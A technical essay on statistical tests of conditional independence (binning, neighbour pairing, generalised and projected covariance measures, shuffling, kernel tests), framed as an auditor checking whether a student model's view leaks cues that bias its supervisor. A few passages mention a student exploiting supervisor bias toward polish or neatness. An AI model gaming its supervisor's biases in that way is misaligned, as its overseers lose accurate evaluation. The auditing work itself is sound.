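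A poor choice of statistic can leave the test with almost no power. Suppose polish raises the chance of acceptance by ten percentage points for both correct and incorrect answers. The supervisor then makes fewer errors on polished correct answers and more on polished incorrect ones. If the two classes are the same size and equally polished, these effects cancel, and a probe that predicts errors from polish alone finds nothing. Computing the difference in error rates separately for each class and adding the absolute values avoids the cancellation. *An Empirical Comparison of Parametric and Permutation Tests for Regression Analysis* (2017) describes that kind of sum for randomised experiments with several groups. A statistic can also compare error rates between clusters of similar views, as researchers did for CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs with human labels.

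### How many items a discrete C requires

C may have many more than two values. It could be the truth combined with the subject of the question and the year of the exam, for example. Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions*, worked out how many items a test then needs. Let C have K values, and let S and V each be yes or no, so that V is a single feature such as "has headings". The test must tell independence apart from any leak at a total variation distance of at least ε from every leak-free distribution, and be right at least two times in three. Up to a constant factor, the number of items needed is

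max( K^(1/2)/ε², min( K^(7/8)/ε, K^(6/7)/ε^(8/7) ) ).

Canonne and colleagues prove that a test with this many items exists and that no test can manage with substantially fewer. For a cue and a feature that are each present half the time, ε = 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2 within each group. Setting the unknown constant to 1 gives these figures, which are useful for the growth and not as a budget:

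| Values of C | Items needed at ε = 0.1 | Items per value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141 | 71 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 31,600 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,780,000 | 1.8 |

Up to about 460 values, the number of items needed grows with the square root of K, the number of values, so a hundred times as many values require only ten times as many items. Beyond that, it grows almost in proportion to K.

The test in the last row is possible even though each value of C has only 1.8 items on average. The test uses only values that occur at least four times, and about one value in ten does so by chance.

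Each group must have at least four items. Within a group, S and V are independent exactly when p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁ = 0, where p₁₀ is the probability that S is 1 and V is 0, and so on. This difference may be positive in some groups and negative in others, so the test adds up its squares. Each term in the expanded square is a product of four probabilities, so an unbiased estimate needs four separate items. An auditor who expects the leak to have the same direction in every group can skip the squaring and use groups of two.

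More detailed cues and views require more items. If S, V and C each have K values and ε is fixed, the number of items needed grows as K^(7/4). For K = 100 that is about 3,200, again ignoring the constant, which is still far below the million cells of the full table. *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* (Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel, 2025) measures the leak differently, by how much information V gives on average about S once C is known. For yes-or-no S and V, its upper bound has the same form as the second term in the formula above, apart from logarithmic factors, so the slow square-root growth for small K disappears.

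The tests in Canonne and colleagues' proofs can't be used directly because their rejection thresholds contain unspecified constants. Kim and colleagues show that shuffling within groups can set the threshold instead. The required sample size still grows at the same rate, and the guarantee on false alarms is exact.

The textbook χ² test is a poor substitute for shuffling when C has many values. Its statistic sums a measure of the gap between observed and expected counts in each group, and the threshold for rejection grows with the number of groups, K. When S and V are yes-or-no variables, each group can add at most its own number of items to the total. With 1,000 items and 10,000 possible groups, the total is at most 1,000, but the 5 per cent threshold is about 10,200, so the test can never reject, even if S and V are identical. Shuffling avoids this problem because empty groups add nothing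 to either the real or the shuffled statistic.

### Text as the conditioning variable

When the student can read an answer, C includes the answer's text. Text is discrete, so the theorem about continuous C does not strictly apply. But almost every long answer occurs only once, so there are almost no examples with the same C to shuffle.

Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, prove that no test can avoid this problem. Suppose a test keeps its false-alarm rate at 5 per cent for all leak-free distributions with a discrete C, and its 1,000 items are drawn without replacement from a pool of 100 million collected earlier. If no text occurs twice in the pool, then within the pool the text determines both S and V, so they are independent given the text. Items drawn with replacement from the pool therefore come from a leak-free distribution, and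 the test rejects at most 5 per cent of the time. Drawing without replacement makes a difference only when the same item would have come up twice, which has a probability below 1 per cent. The test's power on the real data is therefore at most about 6 per cent, whatever the leak.

Grouping by content works for one-word answers and multiple-choice questions because they repeat often. For essays and proofs, an auditor has to treat different texts as roughly equivalent, which requires an assumption about how they differ.

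### Smoothness and the width of bins

The usual assumption is smoothness. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2020) lets C run from 0 to 1 and requires the distributions of S and V each to change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in C. If the multiple is 1 and C is essay quality on a 100-point scale, one extra point changes the chance of neat handwriting by at most one percentage point.

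A test can then cut the range of C into bins and shuffle within each bin as though C were constant there. But C still varies within each bin, which causes an error. Suppose an essay of quality c has neat handwriting with probability c and formal vocabulary with probability c, independently, so there is no leak. Within a bin of width h, better essays are still more often neat and more often formal, which gives the two features a covariance of h²/12, or 0.0008 with ten bins.

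Such a small covariance is harmless in a small sample. For a one-sided test based on the average covariance within bins, a normal approximation gives a false-alarm rate of about 7 per cent with 1,000 essays, 12 per cent with 10,000 and 42 per cent with 100,000. With a million essays, the test nearly always raises a false alarm. The rate rises because a larger sample makes the test more likely to detect the dependence that the binning created. Using 100 bins brings the rate for a million essays back to 5.5 per cent.

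Kim and colleagues' 2021 paper turns this into a general rule. Under the smoothness condition above, shuffling is safe with every statistic only if the bins shrink faster than 1/√n. If they shrink more slowly, at least one statistic can have a false-alarm rate arbitrarily close to 100 per cent on smooth, leak-free distributions.

Narrow bins have a drawback too, because they hold fewer items. Neykov and colleagues worked out the smallest leak that any test can reliably detect, allowing for the worst smooth distributions both with and without a leak. When S and V have a fixed number of values, this smallest leak shrinks as n^(−2/5). Canonne and colleagues' formula gives a quick way to see why. To preserve a leak of size ε, the bins should be no wider than about ε, so there are about 1/ε of them. Substituting K = 1/ε into K^(1/2)/ε² shows that the test needs about n = ε^(−5/2) items, and solving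 for ε gives n^(−2/5).

Ignoring constants again, the detectable leak is about 0.06 with 1,000 items and 0.01 with 100,000. Halving it takes 5.7 times as many items, compared with four times in most textbook problems. If S and V are continuous, the exponent depends on how smooth their joint density is. At the first level of smoothness, the exponent is −2/7, so the detectable leak with 100,000 items is about 0.04.

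These rates apply to leaks of at least a given size. Under the smoothness assumption, enough data will reveal any fixed leak, because every dependent distribution lies at some positive distance from all the conditionally independent ones. Sutherland cites Lauritzen for this theorem.

The two requirements on bins conflict. With 100,000 items, the best detection rate requires about 100 bins, while safe shuffling requires many more than 316. Kim and colleagues offer two solutions. The first is to assume a stricter kind of smoothness, which limits relative changes in small probabilities as well as absolute ones. This would exclude a cue that never appears below quality 0.3 and then becomes steadily more common. The second is to shuffle within narrow bins but compute the statistic over wide ones, which keeps most of the power and allows less smooth distributions.

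Smoothness in total variation also excludes some harmless cases. If the supervisor's impression S equals the quality score exactly, the distributions of S for essays scoring 0.600 and 0.601 don't overlap, although the impressions are almost identical. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Wasserstein Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Wasserman and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures change by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the values have to move. The example is smooth by that measure. The paper measures the leak in the same way, and the smallest detectable leak shrinks only as n^(−1/5), up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 32 times as much data.

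All these rates are for a one-dimensional C. Dividing each of five dimensions into ten slices gives 100,000 bins, and at ε = 0.1 the formula for discrete C then requires about 750 times as many items as it does for ten bins. Numerical representations of text often have hundreds of dimensions.

### Pairing neighbours

Fixed bins waste data when items cluster, because some bins hold too many items and others only one. In *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, a follow-up to the 2021 paper with the same main title, Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) let the auditor look at the values of C, but not S or V, before forming groups.

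In the simplest version, we sort 500 essays by quality, pair each with its neighbour, and count the pairs in which the essay with neater handwriting also has the more formal vocabulary. Without a leak, this should happen in about half the pairs. A count of 150 out of 250 would be more than three standard deviations above the expected 125.

For yes-or-no features, a leak-free distribution can deviate from an even split between agreements and disagreements. If the chance of neatness differs by d within a pair and the chance of formality differs by e, the expected excess of agreements over disagreements is d·e. If both differences are one percentage point, the bias is only 0.0001. The bias is also small when only one of the differences is small.

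Chen and colleagues prove a general bound that uses the same product. For pairs, the false-alarm rate exceeds its intended level by at most four times the sum, over all pairs, of the change in S multiplied by the change in V. Suppose the 500 essays are evenly spread and each chance changes by at most one percentage point per point of quality. Neighbours are a fifth of a point apart, so each pair's product is at most 0.000004, and the excess is at most 4 × 250 × 0.000004 = 0.004. A test with an intended false-alarm rate of 5 per cent therefore has an actual rate of at most 5.4 per cent. If the chances can change five times as fast, the bound rises to 15 per cent.

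The change in V in this bound is a total variation distance. If V is a whole text, this distance can be near 1, because hundreds of features that each shift slightly with quality can add up. An auditor can avoid this by first reducing the view to one number, such as the output of a probe trained on other items, and applying the bound to that number.

Chen and colleagues compared shuffling with an oracle, a test that knows all the true distributions, in a model where a hidden common factor adds to both S and V. For weak leaks, shuffling within groups of m items achieves √((m−1)/m) of the oracle's signal-to-noise ratio, because each group in effect uses one item to estimate its own average. Pairs therefore need only twice as many items as the oracle, and groups of six need 1.2 times as many.

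Larger groups add little power and carry a considerable risk of false alarms. In one simulation, S and V both followed the same wavy curve as C changed. With groups of six, the test had nearly as much power as the oracle, while with the largest groups it gave false alarms almost every time in small samples. Some of those large groups met the conditions for a correct false-alarm rate as the sample grows, but reaching that rate would take far more data.

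### What an auditor has to believe

An auditor who uses any of these tests must assume that items with nearly equal C have nearly equal chances of showing each cue, or of showing each feature of the view. This is often reasonable when C is essay quality. A single jump in these chances also does little harm. For example, if a tutor revises every essay that scores above 50, handwriting and vocabulary may both change abruptly at that score, but only one pair in 250 can have an essay on each side of it.

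Rapid alternation is much worse, and ordinary record-keeping can cause it. Suppose two graders supply the trusted scores. One gives only whole marks. The other gives only scores ending in a half mark, such as 61.5, and grades essays from a school that teaches neat handwriting and formal vocabulary. Handwriting and vocabulary may well be independent given the exact score, because the half mark identifies the school. But neighbouring scores such as 61 and 61.5 belong to different schools, so a test that pairs or bins them will show dependence.

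Formally, that is a false alarm, but I doubt an auditor should want to suppress it. A half mark is not part of an essay's quality, and a student that recognises the school from the vocabulary can still predict the supervisor's bias towards neatness. An auditor who does want to control for the school can add it to C and pair essays within each school.

Smoothness is less plausible for text. Changing one sign can make a correct proof incorrect while leaving nearly every word in place, and a supervisor's verdict may change as a result. The product in Chen and colleagues' bound helps somewhat, because a proof's formatting probably does not depend on that sign. The auditor then has to defend smoothness only for the formatting.

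Comparing the results at several bin widths can provide a partial check. If S and V change smoothly, the covariance created by binning falls with the square of the bin width, while a constant leak adds the same amount at every width. In the earlier example, bins of width 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 give covariances of 0.0033, 0.0008 and 0.0002. A leak of 0.02 would raise these to 0.0233, 0.0208 and 0.0202, which level off near 0.02.

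The check cannot distinguish a leak from a pattern finer than the gaps between the items' scores. The two graders, for example, would produce the same levelling off as a leak. Chen and colleagues prove that the average product of changes between neighbours goes to zero as the sample grows, for every distribution with densities, smooth or not. But the convergence can be arbitrarily slow. The bound on false alarms multiplies this average by the number of pairs, so the bound may never become small, however many items an auditor has.

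## Tests based on regression residuals

Pairing and binning compare items with nearly equal C. An auditor can instead use regression to predict the cue S and the view V from C, then subtract the predictions from the actual values. If S and V are independent given C, the two sets of residuals should be uncorrelated. This approach does not need items with nearly equal C, so C can have many dimensions, as long as the regression model predicts S and V from it well enough.

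### Multiplying the residuals

Shah and Peters call their version the generalised covariance measure. Suppose S and V are single numbers, such as the neatness of an essay's handwriting and the formality of its vocabulary, and C is its quality. The test has five steps:

1. Fit a regression that predicts S from C, by any method. Call its prediction f̂(C).
2. Fit another that predicts V from C, and call its prediction ĝ(C).
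3. For each item, multiply the two residuals: Rᵢ = (Sᵢ − f̂(Cᵢ))·(Vᵢ − ĝ(Cᵢ)).
4. Divide the mean of these products by its standard error: T = √n · mean(R) / sd(R).
5. For a level of 5 per cent, report a leak if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

For example, suppose that among essays of a certain quality, 40 per cent are neat (S = 1) and the average formality is 5. A neat essay with formality 7 has residuals of 0.6 and 2, so its product is 1.2. An untidy essay with formality 4 has residuals of −0.4 and −1, so its product is 0.4. The average product tends to be positive if neat essays are more formal than their quality predicts. Without a leak, the products average about zero, and T is approximately standard normal in large samples.

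Step 4 uses the standard deviation of the products. The usual test of partial correlation instead uses the product of the two residuals' standard deviations, which understates the spread of the products if large residuals in S and V occur on the same items. In one of Shah and Peters's examples, C is standard normal, and S and V are each C multiplied by a separate normal variable. S and V are independent given C, but both vary widely when C is far from zero. The products have a variance of 3, while the partial correlation test assumes a variance of 1, so its false-alarm rate at a nominal 5 per cent is about 26 per cent. Testing the residuals for full independence also produces false alarms here, because the size of one residual predicts the size of the other.

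A leak shifts T by √n·ρ/σ, where ρ is the covariance of S and V given C, averaged over C, and σ is the standard deviation of the products. With σ = 1 and 10,000 items, the test has 80 per cent power against ρ = 0.028. Halving the detectable ρ takes four times as many items, compared with 5.7 times for the best binned test. The test needs fewer items because it estimates only ρ, so it misses any leak for which ρ is zero.

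### Why rough regressions can be enough

Let f(C) and g(C) be the true averages of S and V given C, and let ε = S − f(C) and ξ = V − g(C) be the true noise. Each residual is then the noise plus a misfit, such as f(C) − f̂(C), so each product has four parts. Summing over the items and dividing by √n gives

(1/√n)·ΣRᵢ = b + ν₁ + ν₂ + (1/√n)·Σεᵢξᵢ,

where b = (1/√n)·Σ(f(Cᵢ) − f̂(Cᵢ))·(g(Cᵢ) − ĝ(Cᵢ)).

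The threshold of 1.96 is correct for the last term, which contains only noise. The cross terms ν₁ and ν₂ multiply the misfit of one regression by the noise in the other variable. Without a leak, that noise averages zero whatever the misfit, so the cross terms shrink as the regressions improve. The bias b is more dangerous because the two misfits can have the same sign on many items.

Let A and B be the mean squared errors of f̂ and ĝ as estimates of f and g. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |b| ≤ √(n·A·B), so b vanishes if A·B shrinks faster than 1/n, written o(1/n). Shah and Peters prove that T is then approximately normal, under mild conditions on the noise. If the errors shrink fast enough uniformly over a class of distributions, the test has uniform level on that class.

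The regressions can meet this condition even if both converge fairly slowly. If both errors shrink faster than 1/√n, their product shrinks faster than 1/n. With 10,000 items, 1/√n is 0.01, while fitting a correctly specified straight line gives an error of around 1/n, or 0.0001, when the noise has unit variance. If one error shrinks like 1/n, the other can go to zero at any speed. If an auditor knows the exact probability of each cue given C, as a designer who assigns the cues can, A is zero and there is no bias.

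The condition is easy to meet when C is a single quality score, because the averages of S and V only need to change at a limited rate as C changes. It is much harder to meet in high dimensions. Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing*, quote the standard result that the best possible error for a function with s derivatives in d dimensions shrinks like n^(−2s/(2s+d)). Two such regressions satisfy the condition only if s is greater than d/2. For a text embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text) with 300 dimensions, that would mean more than 150 derivatives. An auditor with text as C therefore has to rely on some simpler structure, for instance that only a few features of the text help predict S and V.

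Shah and Peters argue that this kind of assumption is acceptable because analysts have more experience choosing a regression method than guessing a whole joint distribution. An auditor can also compare regression models by their error on held-out items. But that error includes the noise in S or V, so the auditor can detect a model's misfit only when another model predicts better, and cannot show that the best available model's misfit is small.

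### When more data makes the test worse

Suppose there is no leak, the products have unit variance, and the two misfits multiply to 0.01 on average, however many items the auditor collects. T then shifts by 0.01·√n:

| Items | Shift in T | False-alarm rate at nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 17% |
| 40,000 | 2 | 52% |
| 160,000 | 4 | 98% |

The misfits behind these figures are small. If the noise in S and V has unit variance, both regressions need only be off by 0.1 in the same direction, which gives each a mean squared error of 1 per cent of the noise variance. Fitting a straight line to a slight curve can cause such a misfit, as can using a text embedding that omits a feature related to both S and V. As with bins that are too wide, the test will report the misfit as a leak if the sample is large enough.

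Better regressions can remove the bias, but by the theorem on continuous C no regression method can do so for every distribution. Shah and Peters illustrate this with an example in which S and V are each the wave exp(−C²/2)·sin(aC) plus their own normal noise. They used boosted regression trees, which add up many small decision trees. For each sample size they tried (100, 1,000 and 10,000 items), they found a frequency a at which the test's false-alarm rate exceeded 5 per cent. If the regressions missed a fast wave and predicted zero everywhere, the product of the two misfits would average about 0.29, and the test would give a false alarm about 60 per cent of the time even with 100 items.

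The test did well on gentler waves with a few hundred items. Shah and Peters simulated 100 data sets at each of five sample sizes between 50 and 400. The false-alarm rate was acceptable once the sample was large enough to estimate the averages. When they added 0.2·S to V to create a leak, the test usually detected it at the larger sample sizes.

The choice of regression matters more when C has several dimensions. Scheidegger, Hörrmann and Bühlmann (2021), in *The Weighted Generalised Covariance Measure*, simulated leak-free data with ten-dimensional C and up to 400 items. Regressions that fitted a smooth curve to each dimension and added the curves together gave roughly correct false-alarm rates when the true averages were also such sums, but too many false alarms when the dimensions interacted.

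Shah and Peters, like Lundborg and colleagues, advise against computing residuals on held-out items for their tests, although this is the usual practice in machine learning. The condition concerns the regression's errors on the tested items, which are often smaller when the regression has been fitted to those items. This advice suits regressions that smooth the data. A large neural network that memorises its training items would leave residuals of zero and nothing to test, so an auditor using one needs held-out items.

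### Leaks that average to zero

Suppose neat writers use more formal vocabulary than untidy writers in weak essays, but less formal vocabulary in strong ones. If the covariance between neatness and formality is 0.05 in the weaker half of the essays and −0.05 in the stronger half, it averages to zero, and the generalised covariance measure detects the dependence no more often than its false-alarm rate. A student that can judge quality as well as vocabulary could still use both patterns to predict neatness.

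Scheidegger and colleagues therefore multiply each product of residuals by a weight that depends on C. With a weight of +1 for weak essays and −1 for strong ones, the weighted products in this example average 0.05. They offer two ways to choose weights when the pattern is unknown.

In the first, the auditor sets aside part of the data, 30 per cent in their simulations, and regresses the products of residuals on C to estimate where they are positive. The sign of that estimate is the weight for each remaining item. If neatness and formality are both yes-or-no features that half of the essays have at every level of quality, 1,000 essays leave 700 for the test, and with the correct signs T centres on about 5.4. The data used to choose the signs must be separate, because an auditor who chose them on the same items could make every weighted product positive and would always find a leak.

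The second way uses several fixed weights on the full sample. For a one-dimensional C, Scheidegger and colleagues use one constant weight and seven that switch from −1 to +1 at different values of C. The test compares the largest of the eight |T| values with the largest of eight simulated normal variables that have the same correlations.

In one of their simulations, with 200 items and 1,000 repetitions, V depended on S through a curve that ranged from a straight line to a parabola. The unweighted test was best when the curve was nearly straight. With the parabola, the covariance was positive for positive C and negative for negative C. The unweighted test's power then fell to 5 per cent, its significance level, while both weighted tests kept considerable power.

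Scheidegger and colleagues also counted how many variables each test found relevant for predicting an outcome, given all the other variables, in three real or simulated collections:

| Outcome | Variables | Unweighted | Estimated weight | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices in Boston | 13 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Shares of online news articles | 58 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Power from simulated wave farms | 32 | 0 | 11 | 32 |

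The wave farms are the most informative case because the right answer is partly known. The 32 variables are the coordinates of 16 similar machines, so by symmetry probably all of them matter or none does. Moving a machine can raise or lower the total output depending on where the others are, which is the kind of effect that averages to zero. The house prices show the disadvantage of weighting when the dependence is simple.

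Weights cannot help if the covariance is zero at every value of C. Lundborg and colleagues give the example of independent standard normal variables S and C, with V equal to S² plus noise. Large positive and large negative values of S both raise V, so the covariance is zero even though V carries information about the magnitude of S.

This problem cannot arise if S and V are both yes-or-no variables, because zero covariance given C then means independence given C. In this case, the power of the test with an estimated weight tends to 1 against every leak, if the regressions are accurate enough and the auditor can estimate the signs consistently. This includes the earlier example of headings and accept-or-reject verdicts with a continuous quality score, where assuming accurate regressions makes a useful test possible.

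### Views with many coordinates

A student's view is usually a text or an image, which an auditor might represent by an embedding with hundreds of coordinates. Shah and Peters extend their test to this case by computing T separately for each coordinate and taking the largest |T|. They again set the threshold by simulating normal variables with the same correlations. They prefer the maximum to a sum of squares because the maximum's bias is no larger than the worst single bias, whereas a sum accumulates the biases of all the coordinates.

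The maximum requires a higher threshold, about 4.0 instead of 1.96 for 768 unrelated coordinates. Detecting a leak through one coordinate with 80 per cent power therefore takes about three times as many items as it would if the auditor knew which coordinate to test. A leak spread thinly over all the coordinates may never push any single T past the threshold. The auditor also has to fit a regression for every coordinate.

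Lundborg and colleagues reduce the whole view to one number chosen to reveal the leak. Their projected covariance measure works as follows:

1. Split the items into two halves.
2. On the first half, train a model to predict S from V and C together. Subtract the part of its prediction that C alone explains. The result is a function ĥ(V,C) that estimates what the view adds.
3. On the second half, use ĥ(V,C) in place of V and carry out the generalised covariance measure.
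4. For a level of 5 per cent, report a leak only if T is above 1.645, since a real leak should make the covariance positive.

Step 2 trains a probe, and step 3 checks whether the probe's output is related to the cue beyond what C explains. In the full version, the auditor also divides ĥ by an estimate of how noisy S is for each item. This optional step can add power.

If the roles in the earlier example are swapped, the cue is the square of the view plus unit noise. A good model then learns that the view adds V² − 1. The cue's covariance with V² − 1 is 2, although its covariance with V is zero. With 100 items in the second half, T would centre on about 2.6.

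If there is no leak, the best possible ĥ is zero, and the trained one consists only of estimation error. The mean product and its standard deviation can then both be close to zero, but the scale of ĥ does not affect T, because making ĥ ten times smaller makes both of them ten times smaller. Lundborg and colleagues prove that T is still approximately normal under a product-of-errors condition in which the error of the second regression is measured relative to the variation in ĥ.

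Lundborg and colleagues show that comparing the prediction errors of two models, one with the view and one without it, loses a great deal of power when each error is estimated on a separate half of the data. An auditor might find this comparison more natural, but even in a simple linear model, an improvement in mean squared error has to be larger than about 1/√n to be detected, whereas their test can detect one of about 1/n. With 10,000 items, and ignoring constants, those thresholds are 0.01 and 0.0001.

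The projected covariance measure tests whether the view changes the *average* of S given C. For a yes-or-no cue, this is the same as testing conditional independence. For a numerical cue, the test can miss a view that reveals only how variable the cue is. This matters less if the auditor tests the supervisor's label L instead of S, because a student trained to minimise squared error learns the average label, so a leak that changes only the spread of the labels does not affect what it learns.

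Because the split is random, two auditors with the same data can reach different verdicts. Lundborg and colleagues therefore recommend averaging T over many splits. A threshold of 2.06 for the average guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent in large samples, but they use 1.645 in their simulations because 2.06 is usually far too cautious.

In *Debiased Conditional Independence Tests for Causal Effects*, Athey, Nareklishvili and Spiess (2025) develop a similar test in economics for whether a treatment, such as job training, affects any of many outcomes. They predict the treatment from the outcomes, then check whether those predictions are related to the treatment after removing what background characteristics explain. This becomes a test for a leak when the cue is the treatment, the view is the outcomes and C is the background characteristics.

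The method requires a yes-or-no cue whose probability given C stays away from 0 and 1. The version that removes the effect of C from both sides also requires the regressions' mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/√n. Athey and colleagues simulated nine kinds of data and compared their tests with a standard joint test based on linear regressions. Their tests often had more than twice the power of the standard test when effects varied between people or were far from normally distributed, with no increase in false alarms.

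All these tests depend on good estimates of the average cue given C. The Rao–Blackwellized predictor test, which Polo, Sun and Banerjee introduced in 2023, allows for a poor model of the cue. The auditor trains any predictor g(V,C) of S and then averages its output over the views that occur with each C, to get h(C). If S and V are independent given C, then

average of (S − g)² − average of (S − h)² = average of (g − h)² ≥ 0.

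Without a leak, averaging out the view therefore cannot make the predictions worse, even if g is a bad model. If g predicts significantly better than h on new items, the view must carry information about the cue. The auditor still needs an accurate estimate of h. The test also loses some power, because the gain from the leak has to outweigh the (g − h)² term.

### Thresholds from shuffling

The thresholds so far assume that T is nearly normal, which can require a very large sample if the cue is rare. If a cue appears in only four of 474 items, a few products determine T.

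Shuffling S among all the items would give a threshold suited to the data, but it breaks the legitimate link between S and C. Ai and Niu (2026) show in *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* that this need not be a problem for residual-based tests. The auditor first computes T as usual. After each shuffle, they refit the regression of S on C, keep the residuals of V unchanged, and recompute T with its new standard deviation. They report a leak if the real T ranks high enough among those from the shuffles.

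Shuffling changes the spread of the products, but dividing by their standard deviation removes that difference. In large samples, the real and shuffled T therefore both follow a standard normal distribution when there is no leak. Ai and Niu prove two guarantees:

- If S is independent of V and C together, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level at every sample size, however bad the regressions are.
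- If S and V are independent only given C, the false-alarm rate approaches the chosen level as the sample grows. This requires the product-of-errors condition, and the regression fitted after each shuffle must also find almost no relation between S and C.

The first guarantee applies, for example, when somebody assigned the cue by lottery. The second covers the usual case, in which better essays are also neater. Ai and Niu verify the extra requirement for ordinary least squares and three related methods, but not for the random forests (averages of many decision trees) that they use in their simulations.

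One of those simulations used real data on 466 mutations in 474 cancer cell lines. Ai and Niu generated an artificial outcome from ten mutations other than the one under test, which guaranteed that there was no leak. For ten rare mutations, the generalised covariance measure gave false alarms 1.3 per cent of the time with the normal threshold and 4.9 per cent with shuffling. For ten mutations that were more common, the rates were 4.9 and 5.1 per cent.

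A false-alarm rate of 1.3 per cent means that the threshold is too high, which makes real effects harder to detect. When Ai and Niu added a real effect of a mutation present in 0.8 per cent of the lines, the test detected the largest effect 42 per cent of the time with the normal threshold and 72 per cent with shuffling. I think this is a good reason to shuffle when looking for a rare cue.

In a second set of simulations, V followed a sine wave in C, and so did S in two of the three designs. The regressions were random forests. Shuffling brought the false-alarm rates of the generalised and projected covariance measures much closer to 5 per cent, although the projected version still gave slightly too many false alarms when the noise in S varied with C. Another method, which draws artificial cues from an estimated distribution, had false-alarm rates of 10.8, 11.7 and 12.5 per cent in the three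 leak-free designs.

Ai and Niu also applied shuffling to a related test that uses a standard regression model for counts. They tried it on a genetic experiment with 950 sham pairs and 50 pairs in which the gene and the intervention were known to be related. They aimed for sham pairs to make up 5 per cent of the reported findings. With shuffling, the share was 4.6 per cent, and the test found 72 per cent of the real pairs. With the usual formula, the share was 6.6 per cent, and the test found 78 per cent of the real pairs. Two methods that randomly flip the signs of the products, a common alternative to shuffling, produced lists in which 59 per cent of the findings were sham.

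Shuffling does not remove the bias caused by the two misfits. It breaks the relation between S and C, so the regression has no relation to misfit, and the shuffled T centres on zero while the real T is still shifted. With 10,000 items and misfits whose product is 0.01, the false-alarm rate is still about 17 per cent.

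## Kernel tests and their false alarms

The covariance of two residuals can be zero even when the view reveals a great deal about the cue, as when V is S² plus noise. Kernel tests avoid this by checking very many functions of S and V at once. With suitable kernels and enough data, they can detect any dependence. But they need accurate regressions for all those functions, and inaccurate ones cause false alarms.

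These tests rest on a theorem that He and colleagues adapted from work that Daudin published in 1980. S and V are independent given C exactly when

average of w(C)·(f(S) − E[f(S)|C])·(g(V) − E[g(V)|C]) = 0

for all functions f, g and w with finite variance. Here E[f(S)|C] is the average of f(S) given C. The generalised covariance measure checks only f(S) = S, g(V) = V and w(C) = 1, and its weighted version allows other choices of w. In the example with the square, f(S) = S² would reveal the leak. An auditor cannot try every function in turn, but kernels make that unnecessary.

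### Similarities and embeddings

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two values are. The most common one is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x,x′) = exp(−(x−x′)²/(2ℓ²)),

where ℓ is the length scale. Two equal values have a similarity of 1, values ℓ apart have 0.61, and values 3ℓ apart have 0.01. For texts or images, the distance between two embeddings can replace x − x′.

Every kernel corresponds to a list of features, which are numbers calculated from x. To get k(x,x′), we multiply the lists for x and x′ feature by feature and add up the results. The linear kernel, x·x′, has one feature, x itself. The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many, and combinations of them can approximate any function with finite variance as closely as we like. We never have to write out this list, because the test uses only the similarities k(x,x′).

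The conditional mean embedding of the cue S is its average feature list among items with a given C. Estimating it means regressing every feature on C at once. The embedding is the average of S given C if the kernel is linear, but with a Gaussian kernel it determines the whole distribution of S given C.

The usual way to estimate the embedding is kernel ridge regression. To predict the features of S at a value c, it takes a weighted sum of the feature lists of m training items. The weights are

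(K + λmI)⁻¹·k(c),

where K is the table of similarities between the training items' values of C, I is the identity matrix, and k(c) lists the similarities of those values to c. The ridge parameter λ penalises complicated predictions. The similarity between a new cue and the prediction is then a weighted sum of m ordinary similarities, so a computer can work with infinitely many features using finite sums.

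### The KCI statistic

The kernel conditional independence test, or KCI, comes from Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*, which they first presented in 2011. In its current form, the auditor calculates the statistic as follows:

1. Predict the features of S from C and subtract the predictions. For each pair of items i and j, multiply the two lists of residuals feature by feature and add up the results to get Aᵢⱼ.
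2. Do the same for V to get Bᵢⱼ.
3. Multiply both by the similarity of the two items' values of C: hᵢⱼ = k_C(cᵢ,cⱼ)·Aᵢⱼ·Bᵢⱼ.
4. Average hᵢⱼ over all pairs of different items.

With linear kernels on S and V, Aᵢⱼ·Bᵢⱼ is Rᵢ·Rⱼ, where R is the product of an item's residuals from the covariance test. In the earlier example, a neat essay with formality 7 had R = 1.2, and an untidy one with formality 4 had R = 0.4. If the two essays have the same quality, the pair contributes 0.48. The statistic is large when essays of similar quality tend to have values of R with the same sign.

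If k_C is 1 for every pair, the statistic is approximately the square of the mean product, so it measures the same thing as the generalised covariance measure. Setting k_C(c,c′) = w(c)·w(c′) gives the weighted version. This is why He and colleagues describe the covariance test as nearly a special case of KCI. The covariance test differs in that it divides by a standard error and, when the view has several coordinates, uses the largest result, whereas KCI adds the squares.

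A kernel that compares only essays of similar quality can detect leaks that average to zero. Suppose again that neatness and formality have a covariance of 0.05 in the weaker half of the essays and −0.05 in the stronger half. Before weighting, each pair of essays contributes on average the product of the covariances in their halves, which is 0.0025 for two essays from the same half and −0.0025 for one from each. If k_C is 1 within each half and 0 between them, the statistic averages 0.00125 instead of zero.

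Zhang and colleagues originally predicted the features of S and C together from C. Their regression therefore also had to reproduce C from itself, which it did imperfectly because of the ridge penalty. *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure* (Bergen, Sejdinovic and Didelez, 2026) identifies this error as an important source of the original test's false alarms. Predicting only S and multiplying by k_C afterwards removes the error.

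### Three ways to set the threshold

If there is no leak and the regressions are perfect, KCI is the squared length of an average of n lists of numbers, each with mean zero. In large samples, every coordinate of that average is nearly normal, so n·KCI behaves like a weighted sum of squared normal variables. Statisticians call this a mixture of chi-squared variables. The weights depend on the data, so no standard table gives the threshold. An auditor can approximate it in three ways:

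- **Simulation.** Estimate the weights from the kernel matrices and draw many random values of the weighted sum.
- **Gamma approximation.** Fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with two parameters, to the mean and variance of the sum. This is faster.
- **Wild bootstrap.** Give each item a random sign, qᵢ = ±1, multiply each hᵢⱼ by qᵢ·qⱼ, and average again. Many repetitions show how large the statistic becomes by chance.

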